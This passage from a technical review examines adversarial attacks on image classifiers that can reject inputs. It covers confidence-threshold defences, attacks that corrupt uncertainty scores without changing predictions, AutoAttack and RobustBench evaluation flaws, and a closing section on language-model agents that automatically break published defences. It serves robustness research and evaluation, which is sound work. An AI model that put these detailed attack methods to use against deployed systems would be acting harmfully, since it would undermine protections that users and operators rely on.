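| Dataset | Underlying training | Lower confidence on *z* | Lower confidence on both | Make the predictions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 50.9% | 12.3% | 65.8% |
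| MNIST | TRADES | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| SVHN | Adversarial training | 42.6% | 49.4% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 44.4% | 48.3% | 48.5% |

The attack on the disagreement was the weakest of the three on one MNIST model and the strongest on the other, so choosing the strongest attack on one model and using only that attack on the other would have missed the strongest attack there. With TRADES, an attacker can make CPR refuse or misclassify almost every digit. On CIFAR-10, CPR's 44.4% is about three points below the network's accuracy with no reject option, a small loss compared with the nine-point gain when refusing altered images carries no penalty.

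The attacks that involve *T*(*z*) need a gradient through CPR's internal search. Chen and colleagues used BPDA and treated *T* as if it left the image unchanged. This gives the true derivative of *T* almost everywhere, because the internal search adds steps of fixed length whose directions depend only on signs. A tiny change to the image normally leaves all the signs as they were, so *T*(*z*) moves by the same amount as *z*.

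The true derivative is still a poor guide, for the same reason as with a filter that rounds pixel values. It doesn't show the attacker how the internal search would change direction if the image changed a little more. Replacing the signs with a smooth function during the attack might provide that information, but Chen and colleagues do not report trying this, and no independent attack on CPR seems to have appeared since. CPR's results are more credible than most because its developers attacked it with its own rule in mind, but CCAT's developers had done the same.

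CPR is also slow to run. On CIFAR-10, its ten search steps and two ordinary predictions take 22 passes through the network per image, compared with one for a confidence threshold.

### Rectified confidence

A confidence threshold accepts confident mistakes, so Pang looked for a better score. The ideal score would be the probability the model gives to the true class, which Pang calls true confidence. If the model's top class has a probability above one half, true confidence is above one half exactly when the answer is right, so a threshold of one half would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. However, computing true confidence requires the true label.

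Pang trains a small extra network to estimate it. The extra network shares the classifier's features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

$$\mathrm{RCon}(x)=c(x)\,A(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the ordinary confidence. The ideal value of $A(x)$ is the probability of the true class divided by the probability of the top class, which is 1 when the answer is right.

The estimate $A(x)$ does not have to be exact. If it is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), rectified confidence is still above one half for right answers and below one half for wrong ones. With ξ = 0.2, the confidence has to exceed 0.556, so 0.6 is high enough.

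- If the answer is right, $A(x)$ is at least 0.9, so the rectified confidence is at least 0.54.
- If the answer is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.4 and the ideal value is at most 0.667. $A(x)$ is then at most 0.767, and the rectified confidence is at most 0.46.

Pang argues that this property prevents an attacker from fooling the classifier and the rejection score at the same time. That holds only where the extra network is accurate, and an attacker can search for images where it is not. Nobody can check its accuracy on a new image without the true label. Pang also acknowledges that only some inputs have the guaranteed separation. In one test, about half of the adversarial inputs had it.

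In practice, rectified confidence achieved very little of the possible improvement. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under a short PGD attack, accuracy was 57.2% on the inputs accepted by a confidence threshold at 95% TPR. Thresholding true confidence instead would have given 88.8%. Rectified confidence reached 58.4% in a similar test.

Pang also designed five attacks on the classifier and the extra network together, each with 500 steps and ten restarts, and reports that rectified confidence still did better than the alternatives. In another test, an attack had to fool the classifier and push the rejection score above its median on the training images. This took an average L2 change of 3.28 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.87 for fooling the classifier alone. But a threshold at the median would reject about half of ordinary images, so 3.28 overstates the protection at any practical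 threshold.

Chen and colleagues later attacked their own trained version by maximising $f_j(x)\,A(x)$ for each wrong class *j*. Its robust accuracy with detection was 48.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with an ordinary threshold. The figures were 44.8% and 46.1% on SVHN, and 91.2% and 91.6% on MNIST. These differences are within the margin of error for 1,000 images, but the small advantage that Pang reported no longer appears.

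### Attacks on the confidence score itself

An attacker can make a reject option useless without changing any prediction. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that lowers the model's confidence where its answer is right and raises it where the answer is wrong. The attack moves the input one step of size ε along the sign of the confidence's gradient to raise confidence, or in the opposite direction to lower it. If the step would change the predicted class, the attack halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

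The model's accuracy doesn't change, so somebody who monitors only accuracy won't notice the attack. On ImageNet, a white-box attack with ε = 0.005, just over one step on the 0–255 scale, made nearly all of the most confident 20% of EfficientNet's predictions wrong. The model's accuracy was 77.7%, so this is close to the worst possible ordering, in which the model is more confident in every wrong prediction than in any correct one.

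The attack also works without access to the model's weights. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the gradients on ten other networks and used the target model only to check its predicted labels. With ε = 0.005, this attack raised the selective risk of a ResNet50, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 7.0% to 43.7%.

They also attacked SelectiveNet, which has a separate output trained to decide what to reject. On one CIFAR-10 model, the error among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 7.72% when the attack followed the gradient of that output, and to 8.29% when it followed the gradient of the ordinary class probability. The rejection score does not always have the most useful gradient, especially for a one-step attack, even though it is the natural target.

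A weakness of the method is that the attacker needs to know the true label to choose the direction. A fraudulent loan applicant may not need it, because they can raise the model's confidence in approval.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) ran similar attacks with many small steps, also without changing any predicted label. Most used Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. On a ResNet for CIFAR-100 with 88.1% accuracy, one attack reduced average confidence from 0.92 to 0.47, with a median of about 43 queries per image.

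Their main measure is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy among predictions of similar confidence. In theory, the worst attack gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of 1/*K*, for *K* classes. With accuracy *q*, the error would then be

$$(1-q)\cdot 1+q\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)=1-\frac{q}{K}.$$

For this model, the theoretical maximum is 0.99. The attack raised the error from 0.05 to 0.61, which is well below the maximum but still enough to make the confidence scores useless for deciding which inputs to reject.

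Lowering confidence was generally easier than raising it. For images on which the ResNet's confidence was near 0.9, lowering it by 0.1 took 8.5 queries on average, and raising it by 0.1 took 36.5. For a vision transformer, the figures were 20 and 884. This is partly because moving from 0.9 to nearly 1 requires a much larger change in the class scores than moving from 0.9 to 0.8. An attacker who only wants to make the model reject inputs may still have the easier task.

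These attacks were also harder to detect as adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, the LID detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.90 for the ordinary Square Attack but 0.54, close to the chance level of 0.5, for the version that lowers confidence. Adding a detector therefore does not reliably protect a confidence threshold.

An attack that only pushes the model's confidence in correct answers below the threshold does not raise thresholded robust error or robust error with detection. To measure its effect, an evaluator needs Chen and colleagues' robust error curve or a cost for rejection.

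The attacker may be the company that runs the model. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how an operator could lower a model's confidence on chosen groups of users, and so deny them service, while keeping its overall performance high. The paper proposes a way to verify the reported confidence, so that an auditor can check whether a refusal reflects real uncertainty. Tests of robustness to altered inputs would not reveal this manipulation, because the inputs are unaltered.

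### Defences proposed in 2026

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many forms of adversarial training under the same conditions. Several raised robust accuracy but made the models' uncertainty scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Choosing among these models by robust accuracy alone could therefore lead to more confident mistakes.

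Sournac and colleagues propose a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. Adding one to each amount gives numbers $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$, and the probability of class *k* is $\alpha_k$ divided by their sum. The system rejects an image if the probabilities are too evenly spread. Training uses an attack to find the change to the image that most shifts the logarithms of the $\alpha_k$, and the network learns to keep them stable. If no logarithm can move by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of $e^{2\rho}$. With ρ = 0.1, a wrong class with a probability of 0.10 could reach at most 0.122.

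That bound would protect a rejection threshold if ρ were known, but training with PGD finds only some of the large shifts and does not rule out larger ones. The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses clean images and AutoAttack examples, and the method improves both accuracy and the ordering of uncertainty. However, AutoAttack does not search for mistakes with low uncertainty, so this comparison does not test the method against an attacker trying to get a wrong answer accepted.

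In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked their own rejection rule. They leave a classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to recover the true label of images designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. They set the thresholds so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

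The table gives the bypass rate, which is the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the verifier also accepts. Each attack had a target class chosen in advance, either at random or by another method, and included the verifier in its objective.

| Dataset | PGD, L∞ up to 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner style attack, L2 up to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% |
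| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Two other L∞ attacks that were not used to train the verifier gave almost the same results as PGD. This is only mildly reassuring, because one of them ended with the same kind of PGD search and each attack targeted only one class per image. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes would probably do better.

The high L2 figures are less surprising given how much the L2 limit of 3 allows. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, every change within the L∞ limit has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the L2 limit permits all of those changes and many more. STL-10's photographs are normally 96 pixels on each side instead of 32, so the same L2 limit allows a much smaller change per pixel, which probably explains why the L2 attack was weaker there.

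## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and automated attackers

CCAT, CPR and the 2026 defences were each tested with attacks chosen by their own developers, so the results cannot be compared directly. A standard test runs the same attacks with the same settings on every model, which prevents developers from choosing weak settings but also means that the attacks are not adapted to each defence.

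The best-known standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They noticed that even papers trying to follow the 2019 guidelines often evaluated their defences badly. They blamed the need to tune an attack's parameters for every new defence, so they built a test that needs no tuning. They recommend it as the minimum test for any new defence.

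| Attack | What it looks for | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | any wrong class | one run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss | each of nine wrong classes | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB | the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| Square | any wrong class, by random changes without gradients | 5,000 queries |

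The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

### A step size that adjusts itself

When PGD uses a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations at a value that depends on the step size. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region and shortens them when progress slows.

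1. Start with a step of 2ε, the full width of the range permitted for a pixel value.
2. At each iteration, take an ordinary gradient step, then combine 75% of it with 25% of the previous move.
3. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, these come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
4. Halve the step if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.
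5. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

Between iterations 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 iterations must raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. If the attack halves its step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the step size shrinks from 2ε to ε/64. For ε = 8/255, that is a drop from 16 to 1/8 on the 0–255 scale.

The checkpoints depend on the total number of iterations. With 1,000 iterations, the first comes at iteration 220, so the attack explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. To test whether doubling the iterations helps, an evaluator must therefore start a new run instead of extending the old one.

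Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD on 43 models trained for robustness under L∞. The table gives the average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD and under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest. The margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score.

| Loss | Fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
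| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits ratio lowered Auto-PGD's average by 5.5 points, while the automatic step lowered it by at most two. Auto-PGD did worse than the best fixed step on some models, mainly those that mask gradients, where the longest fixed step worked best.

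### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by 100 leaves its predictions unchanged but can stop a cross-entropy attack from working. Suppose the true class has a score of 8 and two wrong classes have scores of 6 and 1. The true class then has a probability of 0.88, and the cross-entropy gradient is large enough for the attack to follow. After the multiplication, the gradient rounds to zero, as happened with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss.

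The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this. "Logits" is another name for the raw scores. If $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

The numerator is the true class's lead over its strongest competitor, so the loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong. For scores of 8, 6 and 1, the loss is −2/7. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/700, which is the same value because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either.

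The targeted version uses the true class's lead over the target class in the numerator and replaces $z_{\pi_3}$ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores. Without that replacement, a correctly classified image whose target had the third-highest score would always have a loss of exactly −1, and the attack would have no gradient. The basic formula needs at least three classes and the targeted one at least four, so neither applies to a two-class model.

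The scale of the scores made a large difference to attacks on one CIFAR-10 model. The model classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and Auto-PGD reduced this only to 79.67% with cross-entropy but to 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant. The margin loss also avoids vanishing probabilities but, unlike DLR, has no denominator to cancel a change of scale. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

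### How far the reported accuracies fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. AutoAttack also gave lower figures than those published for all nine randomised models, by more than 10 points for seven. Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at every step when attacking the randomised models.

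The table gives five of the CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, one version | 66.9% | 26.93% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.04% |

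The two models with the highest published figures in this group were less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method, whose published figure was among the lower ones. A researcher using the published figures to choose what to build on would have picked the wrong methods. That seems more serious than the size of any single correction.

Combining four different attacks protected the evaluation when any one of them failed. On one model, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% under the DLR version. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack on any deterministic model. The largest gaps on those models were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

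The sample left out some defences because their authors did not reply or could not provide a model or code. It therefore includes only defences that outsiders could test, and the omitted ones may have been better or worse.

### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions, which are meant to make a fixed test reliable for every entry.

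- The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero. This excludes defences that round their input, such as thermometer encoding. Gradient-free attacks tend to be weaker, and BPDA requires somebody to find a suitable approximation for each defence.
- The same image always gives the same output. This excludes random resizing and DiffPure. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and it also changes what robust accuracy means.
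- The model does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. This excludes Defense-GAN and would exclude CPR.

The excluded groups closely match the three kinds of obfuscated gradients described in 2018. Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, so a defence's absence from it is not evidence against that defence. They say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such defences appears.

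Developers must also publish a paper and share the model's weights with the organisers, who run the test. All entries in a category are tested under the same limit on perturbation size, which for L∞ is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit adaptive attacks, and too few did. RobustBench runs a standard test, AutoAttack, on every entry and also invites adaptive attacks. If any attack lowers an entry's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, the leaderboard lists the lower number as the best known estimate and ranks the entry by it.

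AutoAttack also prints a warning when its result may be unreliable. The warning appears if Square, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added it because of a k-Winners-Take-All model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square 30 times instead of once reduced it further to 7.40%.

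### Current scores and an apparent record

On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Mądry and colleagues' method has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same test, so progress has been substantial, but the top entry still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack.

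For ImageNet, the best model in the collection that Croce and colleagues offer for download had an accuracy of 59.68% under attack and 78.62% on clean images as of 22 May 2026. This is probably not the best result to date. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports beating the previous L∞ record under AutoAttack by 11.4 points with a much larger model and training set. The collection's best models from before that paper are just below 60%, so the new result would be about 71%. The model is not in the collection's table.

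The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry had an AutoAttack score of 75.28%, higher than that of the first. It adds to the first-placed network an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations of each feature around its average. This can block the gradient for the same reason as a filter that rounds pixel values. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which lets the gradient through, lowered the accuracy to 73.10%.

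RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard contains a similar case. The table compares three MeanSparse models with the networks they were built on.

| Dataset | Original network, best known accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

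In all three cases, MeanSparse appeared to add between one and just over two points, and the adapted attack removed the whole gain. These differences are small, but new records often beat old ones by only a point or two. The leaderboard's reliability warning applies to the k-Winners-Take-All model but not to the two CIFAR-10 models with MeanSparse, so the absence of a warning does not confirm a model's reported robustness.

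AutoAttack is much more dependable on ordinary adversarially trained networks. For eleven CIFAR-10 entries, the developers also ran another attack that targets several classes, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. The risk is mainly with models that have an added component. If such a component raises accuracy by one point, the resulting rank means little until somebody has attacked the component itself.

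### Why these scores do not cover models that reject

A RobustBench entry outputs one score per class and cannot reject an input. If somebody submitted a CCAT model, the leaderboard would rank it by its top class alone. Stutz and colleagues measured errors above 90% on SVHN and CIFAR-10 on that basis, so the model would rank close to last.

Running AutoAttack and applying the confidence threshold to the images it returns has the opposite fault, because AutoAttack does not search for confident mistakes. It stops working on an image once any wrong class has the highest probability, even if that is only 0.35 against 0.33 for the true class. If the first attack achieves this, AutoAttack skips the eighteen targeted runs that might have found a confident mistake.

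FAB is particularly unsuitable for this purpose. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so it ends on or very near the boundary between two classes. At the boundary the two classes are tied, so neither can have more than half of the probability. A confidence threshold clearly above one half will therefore reject nearly everything FAB finds.

A less obvious problem with the DLR loss is that it ignores the scale of the scores, which affects confidence.

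| Wrong class | True class | Third class | DLR loss | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 66.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 99.995% |

Maximising DLR does not favour the second outcome, though a threshold of 0.9 accepts only that one. The loss is a poor guide for attacking models that can refuse to answer because of the same property that makes it reliable for models that always answer.

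The effect also appears in Chen and colleagues' tests of CPR on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where attacks that maximised confidence found more errors than AutoAttack did. An evaluator can reuse most of AutoAttack, since Auto-PGD's step rule works with any objective. For a confidence threshold, the attack would maximise the log probability of each wrong class in turn. It should continue after the first wrong answer and keep the most confident one. Evaluators who do this should publish their modified version, because readers who see the name "AutoAttack" will assume the standard one.

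A leaderboard for models that can reject inputs would also have to account for robust models' unusually low confidence. Croce and colleagues found that most of their L∞-robust CIFAR-10 models are less confident than their accuracy warrants. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. For some of these models, the 99% TPR threshold may well be below one half, in which case an attack must also check that the wrong class has the highest confidence.

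### Checking the attack itself

A standard attack gives comparable results only if everyone runs the same one. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why results often aren't comparable. Papers test attacks on different models and with different measures of success. Software libraries contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has checked against the original code. Some attacks also get far more computation than others, through restarts or parameter searches that the comparison does not count.

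The AttackBench benchmark tested 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It gave every attack the same number of queries, counting both forward and backward passes, and kept the best result from each run even if the attack's own code would have returned the last one.

AttackBench records the smallest change each attack needed to cause an error on each image. Suppose attack A needs changes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on three images, and attack B needs 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The best known results, taking the smaller change for each image, are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Robust accuracy can be plotted against the size of the permitted change, with one curve for each attack and a lower curve for the best known results. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and the lowest one, and is 100% when the two coincide. A and B get the same score here because each needs an extra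 0.1 on one image.

The most striking result was for Auto-PGD, whose optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to small differences in the code, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two papers that both report testing with Auto-PGD could therefore have used attacks of very different strength. Before testing a new defence, evaluators can easily check their code by running it on a public model with a well-established score. If it finds far fewer errors than others have found on that model, the fault is in the code or its settings.

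Optimality scores attacks relative to one another, so it can identify a poor attack without showing that a good one finds every adversarial example. If all 102 attacks missed the same examples, the best of them would still score close to 100%.

Other checks examine a single run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) proposes six, all of which a program can compute.

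- The gradient is missing or zero.
- The model's output varies too much from one query to the next for the attack to use.
- The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not one.
- The loss was still improving when the run ended.
- Examples that fool a substitute model do not fool the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the change.

Several of these checks automate advice from the 2019 guidelines, and each indicates what to fix in the attack. For example, the problem that the third detects can be fixed just by changing which image the attack returns. But the checks assume that the attack's objective matches the defence. A cross-entropy attack on CCAT could have smooth gradients, converge and pass the checks while missing almost every confident mistake.

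### Planting hard cases during training

In their November 2026 audit, Jung and Szyller change the training data but not the attack. They mislabel some CIFAR-10 images and call them "canaries", a term from privacy research for records that an auditor plants in training data.

To choose them, they first trained a reference model without canaries. For each training image, they took the margin *m*, which is the true class's score minus the runner-up's, and estimated how small an attacker could make it:

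$$s(x)=m(x)-\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1.$$

If the margin is 2, the absolute values of its gradient sum to 80 and ε is 8/255, the estimate is 2 − 80 × 8/255 ≈ −0.51, so a small change should be enough to switch the answer. They chose the 500 images with the lowest estimates. After training, they counted only the canaries whose wrong label the model had learned, and reported the share they could switch back within 8/255.

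| Adversarial training method | Ordinary attack success rate | Canaries learned | Learned canaries switched back | Switched back, as a share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals differences between defences that the ordinary attack misses. The last column, calculated from their figures, makes this less clear. TRADES seems far better than Mądry and colleagues' method when the rate is taken over learned canaries only, but the two are almost equal when it is taken over all canaries. The model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method learned fewer wrong labels, and probably different ones, so the rates in the fourth column are for different sets of images. A fair ranking would need canaries that all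 three models had learned.

The audit also tested two certified defences. One was randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and proves a safe L2 distance. Its average certified distance was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No search succeeded inside a certified distance for either defence, as expected if the proofs and code are correct, so canaries could help find implementation errors.

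### Language models as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues claimed that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and colleagues argue instead that a fixed test can mostly estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts which defences it accepts. The two views are compatible, because the restrictions remove many of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. We can't tell from either view whether a program could read an unfamiliar defence, work out why PGD fails and write a better attack.

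*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language-model agents can break published defences. The agents receive each defence's paper and code and must produce adversarial examples within the stated limit. A program can score the result by measuring the change to each image and running the defence on it, so an agent gets no credit for a convincing explanation of an attack that does not work.

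One part of the benchmark contains defences from teaching exercises, with short, tidy code. The other contains code that researchers released with their papers, which is longer, often badly organised and sometimes dependent on outdated software.

| Agent | Teaching exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
| Best on research code | 54% | 21% |

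Both agents did far worse on research code than on exercises, and their ranking reversed between the two. Success on exercises is therefore a poor guide to how useful an agent would be to a researcher. Much of the difficulty seems to come from getting other people's code to run and computing gradients through it, which is also a large part of the work for human attackers.

These rates come from models that are now old. Carlini published the agents' logs in *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, which lists the models as GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and o3 combined with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so 21% is best read as a minimum for what automated attackers can do.

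Even that minimum refutes the strongest form of the 2020 claim, since an agent that adapts its attack to one real defence in five has automated some of the work. It does not refute the narrower claim that no single fixed strategy works on every defence, which the MeanSparse results support. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of all three models, and applying a known technique in the right place corrected the error. An agent might be good at diagnosing where to apply a known technique.

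Two problems would remain even with much better agents. First, many of the benchmark's defences are old enough that a model's training data could include descriptions of successful attacks on them, so a high success rate there might not carry over to new defences. Second, when an agent fails, the evaluator learns little about the defence. A failure would be more informative if the agent broke nine defences in ten, but a different kind of attack could still break the new defence.
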